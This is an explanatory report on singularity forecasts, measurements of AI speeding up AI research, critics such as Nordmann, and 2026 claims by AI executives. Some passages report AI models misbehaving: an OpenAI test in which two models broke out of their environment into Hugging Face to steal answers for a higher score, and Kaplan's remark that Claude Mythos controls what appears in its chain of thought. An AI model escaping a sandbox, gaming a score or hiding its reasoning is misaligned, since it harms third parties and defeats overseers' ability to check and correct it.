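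In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he believes Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the recent rise was also a single step, because adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. He thinks someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The higher estimate is some evidence of continuing acceleration, but the difference is small compared with METR's confidence interval.

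OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains his company's acceleration differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports that progress sped up steeply in 2026 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and only in small part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR's guess of 80 percent concerns another company and also covers later stages of training, so both accounts may be right.

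Total growth can look faster than exponential even when none of its parts has a rising growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of AI company revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, though neither company's own rate needed to rise. Something similar could happen to an index of AI capabilities if a fast-improving method gradually replaced one that was improving more slowly.

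### Algorithms and computing power

The speed of the feedback also depends on where the gains come from. If better models required ever larger computers, each round of improvement would have to wait for chip factories and power stations to be built. Better algorithms need only new software, but finding them takes experiments that also use computers.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. But he still considered compute possibly the most important resource for AI research.

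He also compared models' AECI scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four and still scored well below o3. Kaplan attributes gains like o3's to reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. A single measure of how fast AI is improving can therefore miss much of the progress.

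Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, counting only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The paper compares this with an older estimate of threefold a year, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

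Experiments on small models suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or a little less than twofold a year. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Their small scale matters because some improvements have a larger effect at larger scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design increases as models get larger. The effects of better algorithms and more compute are therefore hard to separate.

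### Which value of p do the measurements support?

The test used for Moore's law can also be applied roughly to AI software, and it shows how uncertain p is. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose that research effort also grows fourfold a year.

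Two published estimates of how much more efficient algorithms become each year lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion. If they become three times as efficient, their efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year, and each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much effort as the last. That is above the limit of two for an explosion and gives a p of about 0.7. If they become six times as efficient, each doubling takes only about 1.7 times as much effort as the last, and p is about 1.2.

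Even this range is too narrow, because Anthropic's spending also pays for serving customers and the efficiency estimates cover other companies. The calculation also assumes that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the research that people and machines can do, but some experiments may need more chips however good the software is. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. They note that this assumption rules out an explosion from software alone, so their model is not evidence against one.

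Progress may also not follow a smooth equation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when one new model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come just as suddenly. If it did, estimates of p from earlier years would be a poor guide to later progress.

The measurements therefore support no particular value of p. They show that AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps doubling its pace at one leading company, and that the feedback Hanson and Thorstad doubted is strong enough to measure. Repeated measurements would be more informative. A second doubling in less time than the first, without a matching rise in spending or staff, would be good evidence that p is above 1.

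### Faster progress and harder decisions

The equation describes how quickly machines get better at improving AI, not how difficult their decisions are to follow, so even a high value of p would not mean that people could no longer understand those decisions. For example, next year's model might approve the same loans as this year's, for the same reasons, at a tenth of the cost. Slow progress could also lead to minds that people cannot understand. If Vinge was right that some minds are as far above ours as ours are above a dog's, people would be unable to understand them whether they took a year or a century to arrive.

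Speed matters more directly to the people who study the systems. Suppose researchers need a year to work out how a model makes a certain kind of decision. Their findings will be one generation out of date if a new model arrives every year, and six generations out of date if one arrives every two months, even if each model is no harder to study than the last. Pachocki expects AI to speed up work on monitoring and alignment as well, but probably not enough for pretraining to advance safely as fast as it could.

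New models may also be harder to study. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when told to. This would be a problem even if progress were slow, but fast progress leaves people less time to find another way to check a model's reasons.

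AI can also reduce how much people have to follow, for example by shortening a proof. And people can slow the decisions themselves. The bank could have its system wait for the employee's approval on the largest loans, and have her check a sample of the rest. Kaplan proposes something similar for AI companies, which would wait for a time before using each new frontier model to develop its successor. Both kinds of delay cost money, and a company that waits may fall behind one that does not.

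## Are singularity forecasts evidence or speculation?

How long a company should wait depends partly on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but critics often dismiss singularity forecasts as speculation, for at least three different reasons. Some say the idea is too vague to test. Others say forecasters keep getting the dates wrong. Still others say forecasters base a conclusion on several assumptions and then treat it as settled. A forecast can have one of these faults without the others. For example, predictions of the exact day the world will end have all been wrong so far, but they were precise enough to test.

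### Is the idea too vague to test?

Hanson organised the 1998 debate partly to make the concept of the singularity less vague. In one of the messages collected by Finney and colleagues, he complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what would change or why, and that discussions listed possibilities without examining any of them closely. He hoped that people would do better if they all examined Vinge's version. Five days later, after Vinge had answered with another list of scenarios, Hanson gave up and concluded that the concept meant only that there would be big changes once superhumans exist.

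On that reading, almost nothing could count against the idea, because any new kind of mind would probably bring big changes of some sort. The first entry on Vinge's list was that the singularity doesn't happen "(or is not recognizable)", so even a world that looked ordinary would not prove him wrong.

Sullivan argued in the same debate that the singularity had already happened. He said that markets and companies link many minds into something that can do what no single person could grasp, such as sending people to the Moon, and that they dissolve and regroup when the job is done. He thought language, money, writing and law had made this possible. Vinge recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, an audience member had dated one version of the event to centuries earlier. In 2026, others announced that it had just arrived. People who date the singularity to the rise of commerce probably mean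 a different event from those who date it to 2030.

Newer terms have not solved the problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Although the researchers had all read the same definition and could try the same systems, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, while 52.4 percent thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

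Vinge's forecast of superhuman machines is easier to test than his concept of the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed signs to watch for. If the singularity was approaching, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He thought the time this took had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. If the singularity was not approaching, hardware improvements would begin to level off early in the 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of such complicated machines. This would have counted against his forecast, but the number of transistors on the best chips kept rising for at least two more decades.

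All these signs are about what machines can do or how fast ideas spread. Vinge gave no sign by which people could tell whether they were losing the ability to understand.

### How good were the dates?

Vinge quotes Good's forecast from the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. No one built one. A single miss does not show that Good's reasoning was bad, since someone who calls events "more probable than not" should expect some of them not to happen, but his forecast was still wrong by decades.

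Vinge knew that such forecasts had failed before. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising intelligent machines for thirty years, so Vinge named specific years to keep his own forecast from being pushed back. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, and bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He expected the singularity around 2045, about 15 years after the end of Vinge's range.

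| Author | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probably than not | Missed |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence no earlier than 2005 | Correct |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence no later than 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity around 2045 | Open |

Five famous dates from three men are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill. More recent forecasts cover shorter periods, so more of them can already be checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent predictions and had graded five by September 2026. Only one was correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete,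 and Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also marked as missed Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code that year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

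These results differ partly because the Ledger scores a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never does. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei's forecast was early, whereas hospitals still need radiologists. The Ledger also covers predictions selected for how loudly they were made, and people seldom make loud predictions of modest progress. Todd has a stake in the matter because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he judged his own forecasts too slow.

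The period covered also matters. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was close to the result on most of five tests of skills used in AI research. Most of those forecasters were young AI professionals who already expected rapid progress. Todd's period extends into 2026, when METR found that progress at Anthropic was nearly twice as fast as before.

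### What the sceptics got wrong

Vinge found reason to doubt that machines would ever wake up in the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose, a mathematician, held that mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer program can do. Searle, a philosopher, held that a program only manipulates symbols, so it understands nothing however well it performs. If mathematical insight means finding proofs that have eluded mathematicians, Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts heavily against Penrose's argument. It doesn't count against Searle's, because he never denied that a program might perform well.

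The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. That happened the next year, if a proof that a mathematician steered and Claude largely worked out counts as AI solving the problem.

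Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The hopeful experts scored (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and the doubtful ones (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. The doubtful experts did worse than someone who always says 50 percent, who would score 0.25, but one question is not enough to rank people.

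Some sceptics also dismissed the forecasts too soon. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, Lovely quotes two White House AI advisers from around that time. David Sacks said that the forecasts of doom had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had now effectively been proved wrong. But most of those forecasts were for 2027 or later, so a weak product launch in 2025 could not have disproved them.

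Good's forecast was decades too early, while most forecasters of the past two years were too late. The record therefore does not support a simple correction such as adding twenty years to whatever enthusiasts say. Neither Good nor the recent forecasters predicted when people would stop understanding AI decisions, so nobody has a track record on that question.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, gives the most careful version of the third complaint. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticizes statements that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. By the second half of the sentence, people have forgotten the "if" and are debating an imagined future as though it were on its way. The paper is mainly about nanotechnology and the enhancement of human bodies, but Nordmann meant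 the criticism to apply more widely.

One of his examples is the argument that if machine intelligence leads to machines that act more and more on their own, legislators need to change criminal law to hold machines responsible. This assumes that such machines will come and that the law must hold them responsible, when it could hold their owners or makers responsible instead. In 2007 nobody knew whether the first assumption was true. AI agents now act on their own for hours at a time, so it has largely been borne out, but the second assumption is no better supported than it was then.

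Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. They didn't have to assume a scientific breakthrough or write an ethics for life under water. He thought concern was scarce, and that people who devoted it to remote possibilities would have less for the technologies already changing their lives.

Vinge's claim about understanding also depends on a series of "ifs":

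1. Machines come to match the best human experts.
2. They go on to improve far beyond them, which is where Thorstad's doubts about growth apply.
3. The resulting minds differ from ours in kind, not just in speed.
4. No explanation, from the machines or anyone else, can then make their decisions clear to people.

If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance, the combined chance is 13 percent. A forecaster can therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the conclusion.

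Multiple possible routes to a singularity can also make a forecast more likely to come true. In the 1998 debate, John Clark said that nanotechnology or quantum computers might also lead to one, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere". If four independent routes to superhuman intelligence each had a 30 percent chance of success, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real routes share obstacles, so the true figure would be lower. Extra routes help only with the first two steps, because a forecaster must still argue that people could not understand the machines, however they were built.

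Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, made the same criticism of the singularity itself, accusing it of resting on "simple-minded" extrapolation. One of his examples was a device that lets paralysed people spell words by concentrating. It transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute four years later. Enthusiasts calculated that at this rate of improvement it would be as fast as speech by 2020.

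Two measurements cannot support a forecast of 2020, because they fit both exponential and linear growth, which give very different dates. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits a minute by the same conversion. If the device had kept getting 20 times faster every four years, it would have reached that speed around 2013. If it kept gaining 9.5 bits a minute each year, it would get there in the twenty-seventh century.

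Nordmann was less careful with his own evidence. He argued that technical progress had slowed because his grandmother had seen cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the telephone arrive, while he had seen little that compared. One reader of the article shared this impression until he listed the changes since 1957.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for writing that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that might well be false. He compared this to creationists telling biologists to accept creationism as just another unproven theory unless they can prove evolution absolutely. He did not find human-level AI credible. He had a point about the burden of proof, since being unable to rule something out is no reason to expect it. But researchers now think human-level machines are more likely than not by 2050, so the possibility deserved the attention that Nordmann wanted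 to withhold.

### What forecasters expect now

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an early survey of experts, whose median estimate gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has since run a larger series of surveys, which define the term as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The latest took place in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers thought such AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving:

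| Survey | Year of even odds |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If human-level AI were always thirty years away, as an old joke has it, the forecast date would have moved later as time passed.

The wording of the question matters more than any of these changes. Researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098, 56 years later than those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see how both answers could be right, because machines that could do every task could do the tasks of any occupation. The survey does not establish why the difference is so large. People may think of a benchmark when they read "task" and of someone they know, such as their dentist,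 when they read "occupation".

The sample has limits too. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the acceleration that METR found, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would expect today.

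The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its dates much more often. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027. By January 2026, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the group expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. It later moved its dates earlier again.

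*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains one such revision. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because measurements seemed to show that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every four months, not every five and a half. But he also decided, because a new model had impressed him, that replacing programmers would take an AI that could handle one-year tasks rather than three-year tasks. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the new rate, so this change of judgement alone may account for about a third of the revision.

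In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what length of task to require. They added other methods, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI progress had been 1.7 times as fast as before. They applied several methods to the new figures.

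| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
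| Use a simple model of an explosion driven by software | During 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use figures from the same company, Anthropic. If its recent progress was unusual or METR misread it, several of the dates would be wrong together. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed to predict the recent speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even its fastest version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent.

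A surprising measurement should raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave the speed-up a 4 percent chance beforehand, that METR would report it 80 percent of the time if it was real, and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. After reading the report, she should give it a chance of

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

Lifland and colleagues had reason to go further than this because they had other evidence of rapid progress and had concluded that their model was wrong. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. The group's dates had moved by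 several years in both directions within a year, so anyone who relies on the new ones should allow for another large revision.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, rather than something like a separate species. They still expect AI's abilities to improve quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials to finish.

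They also doubt that AI can yet do research on its own. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly on these. Kapoor and colleagues instead asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research and had experts review the resulting papers. The experts unambiguously rejected them. This is better evidence about research than a coding benchmark, but it is an early result, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the two groups will have less to disagree about.

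Much of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. For example, AI could replace the researchers inside one company in 2027 while hospitals, courts and schools take decades to adapt.

### Better at everything includes explaining

None of these current forecasts is about whether people will understand AI's decisions. The definitions of high-level machine intelligence and of a superhuman AI researcher mention ability, cost and who would be worth employing. Kapoor and colleagues write about the pace of change. A reader who concludes from "AI will beat the experts by 2028" that nobody will understand AI by then is adding a claim that the forecast does not make.

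The step is open to question because explaining is also a task. An AI that was better than top experts at virtually everything would presumably be better than the best teachers at finding out what a student has misunderstood and choosing an example that helps. Its decisions might be harder to understand than any person's, but its explanations would also be better. Anyone who forecasts that people will not understand AI decisions would have to argue that the decisions will become harder to understand faster than the AI gets better at explaining them, or that the AI will not explain them honestly.

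Forecasts of automated research give some support to a milder worry. Human researchers learn how a system works partly by building it, so if a company stopped employing them, fewer people could understand its systems, even if the systems were no harder to understand.

### Can anyone forecast something that has never happened?

Defenders of singularity forecasts can reply that critics are asking for impossible evidence. No one has ever lived alongside smarter-than-human minds, so there are no earlier cases to count. People can assess such an event only by argument and indirect evidence, and they have to decide what to do before it happens, because it may be too late to prepare if they wait for a good track record.

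Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Following Nordmann, they criticized bold claims with little support, and found that many papers relied on machines becoming conscious or self-aware without showing that this would happen. But they also wrote that people can't prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only peer-reviewed work, although they said the debate takes place mostly in blogs and books. It therefore missed the recent measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development.

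The defenders are right that a first event can be forecast without earlier examples. Engineers can predict whether a bridge of a new design will stand because they have tested the steel, the cables and the soil, and know how these behave together. Researchers have begun to collect this kind of evidence for the claim that machines will surpass experts, but they have hardly begun to do so for the claim that people will be unable to understand the machines. Nordmann advised looking at the present conditions that decide whether the "if" can come true, which here means testing how well people learn from systems that already outperform them.

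### What would count for or against

Researchers could test Vinge's view by building on the experiment with AlphaZero and the grandmasters. They could have experts study an AI system's successful decisions with the best AI tutor available, then see how well the experts decide new cases of the same kind, and repeat this with each generation of models. If experts learned less and less as the systems improved, despite better tutoring, that would be evidence for Vinge's view, while steady learning would be evidence against it.

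Another test would vary how long the experts study. If they got 40 percent of new cases right after 10 hours of study, 60 percent after 100 and 80 percent after 1,000, the obstacle would be mostly time, as with Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. If they scored 40, 45 and 45 percent, and the AI system scored 95, something other than time would be holding them back. That is the result one would expect from Vinge's comparison with dogs, but it would not prove that the system had a different kind of mind, since the tutor might be poor.

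The Riemann proof provides a slower test. If in ten years number theorists can teach its central estimate to their students and use the method to prove other theorems, the proof was only new and badly explained. If many good mathematicians have tried by then, with AI's help, and can still only check the steps, Litt's other possibility will look more likely.

Surprising moves, unreadable networks and overlong code should not count for either side, since none of them requires a system smarter than people.

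Both sides would also need to commit to the test's terms in advance. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss a successful lesson by saying that the system was not yet smart enough, and a sceptic could dismiss a failed one by saying that the experts had not tried for long enough. The AI Futures Project's definition would make a reasonable threshold, because an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is superhuman by most people's standards. If people could still learn from such an AI as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, defenders of Vinge's view would have to say how much smarter a mind must be before people can no longer follow it.

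## How has the idea changed what people expect and decide?

Between June 2025 and July 2026, three leaders of major AI companies announced, without waiting for tests of this kind, that the singularity was close or had already begun. By November, they and their rivals were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to smarter machines. They used Vinge's vocabulary but mostly left out his claim that people would be unable to understand what came next.

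### From the foothills to "we are in it"

*The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. Nobody outside an event horizon can see what is inside, but Altman wrote that most of the path ahead was now lit. He expected systems that produce new insights in 2026 and thought useful robots might arrive in 2027. In the 2030s, he expected intelligence and energy to become abundant, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

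Altman described Kurzweil's version of the singularity rather than Vinge's. He called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so change arrives gradually and people get used to each wonder. He admitted that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he didn't suggest that they would fail to understand the discoveries once they had them. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

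On 19 May 2026, Demis Hassabis ended more than two hours of product announcements at Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." According to Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (2026), he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still expected human-level AI around 2030, possibly 2029, and thought AI was helping engineers improve AI but was not yet improving on its own.

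Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that he was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. Three days later, Sam Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took him to mean that AI could now improve itself and might be hard to control, but the remarks it quotes don't define the term, and Musk didn't define it either.

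None of the three said that AI systems were making decisions people could not understand. An incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier, which many people connected with the July statements, is evidence against this. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hugging Face's investigators later counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days. OpenAI's researchers had failed to predict the break-in, but the explanation was simple, since stealing the answers was a way to get a high score.

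### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam collects their answers. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman himself believed it. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast if runaway self-improvement had already begun. Yampolskiy said that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity". James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only one who agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI was no longer under human control.

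Bostrom was less dismissive in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, where he compared the situation to falling into a black hole. A person glides over the event horizon and everything still seems the same as before. If he is right, Altman could be correct even though daily life seems ordinary, but Altman could hardly have noticed the crossing either. Bostrom also named a sign that people can check for, recursive self-improvement, but he saw only its "first stirrings" because current systems don't keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

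In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses Altman's own picture of the curve to argue against him. Seth says that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat. The feeling of having reached a critical moment would therefore have been just as strong ten years earlier, so it is not evidence that such a moment has arrived.

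The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant, so he tried several definitions himself:

- If the singularity means technology growing beyond human control, it has not arrived, because people can still switch the systems off.
- If it means people merging with AI, as Kurzweil expects, that has not happened.
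- If it means that nobody can see into the future any longer, Marcus didn't think things had reached that point.
- If it means machines that far surpass every human, as in Good's paper, he called the idea laughable. He and the researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten things that AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do, and he thought current systems could do two at most.

His count is the part most likely to be out of date. The list includes a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and he wrote four months before the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the list also includes an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and no item tests whether people can understand what the systems do.

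Jon Crowcroft, who studies computer networks at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on incompetence. He told Live Science that engineers routinely build test environments that programs can't escape from, and that he had helped design one for confidential health data. He accepted that AI was slowly beginning to drive its own improvement, but pointed out that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. The mechanism Good described requires more than this, because the machine must eventually do the designing.

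Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of the singularity "made up", according to The Week. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he urges Washington not to let "science fiction" influence its policy. But in September he himself declared that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved artificial general intelligence, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has a commercial interest in impressing customers without frightening governments.

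### How a forecast can help to make itself true

Sociologists were studying the effects of technological forecasts long before these announcements. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente reviewed the research and argued that expectations attract money and researchers and define the roles of companies, laboratories and governments. Van Lente had already described how researchers promise a result to win support, funders turn the promise into a target, and the researchers then have to meet it.

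Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps that told their suppliers what equipment they would need and when. Each company expected its rivals to keep to the schedule, so it spent what it needed to keep up. The eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites was partly the work needed to make the prediction come true.

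Belief in the singularity could speed up AI development by persuading investors to pay for it. It could also help make AI harder to understand. If funders believed that nobody would ever be able to explain the decisions of advanced systems, they would have little reason to pay researchers to try.

To explain the belief's appeal, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found in both a dissatisfaction with a limited and mortal world, confidence that a perfect one will replace it, and the promise of new bodies for those who live there. He also argued that such promises bring researchers public attention and help them win funding.

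Some people building AI use religious language. An Anthropic presentation from several years ago described its "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints an Axios report. Theology has also long included the idea of a mind that decides wisely for reasons nobody can grasp. This resemblance to religion doesn't make the forecasts false. But anyone who wants to rely on an AI system's decisions needs a record of how they turned out, rather than the faith that believers place in a god's decisions.

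### Can anyone stop it?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought that governments would press on even if they were terrified of it, because automation gives such a large advantage in business and war. He argued that a country that banned automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

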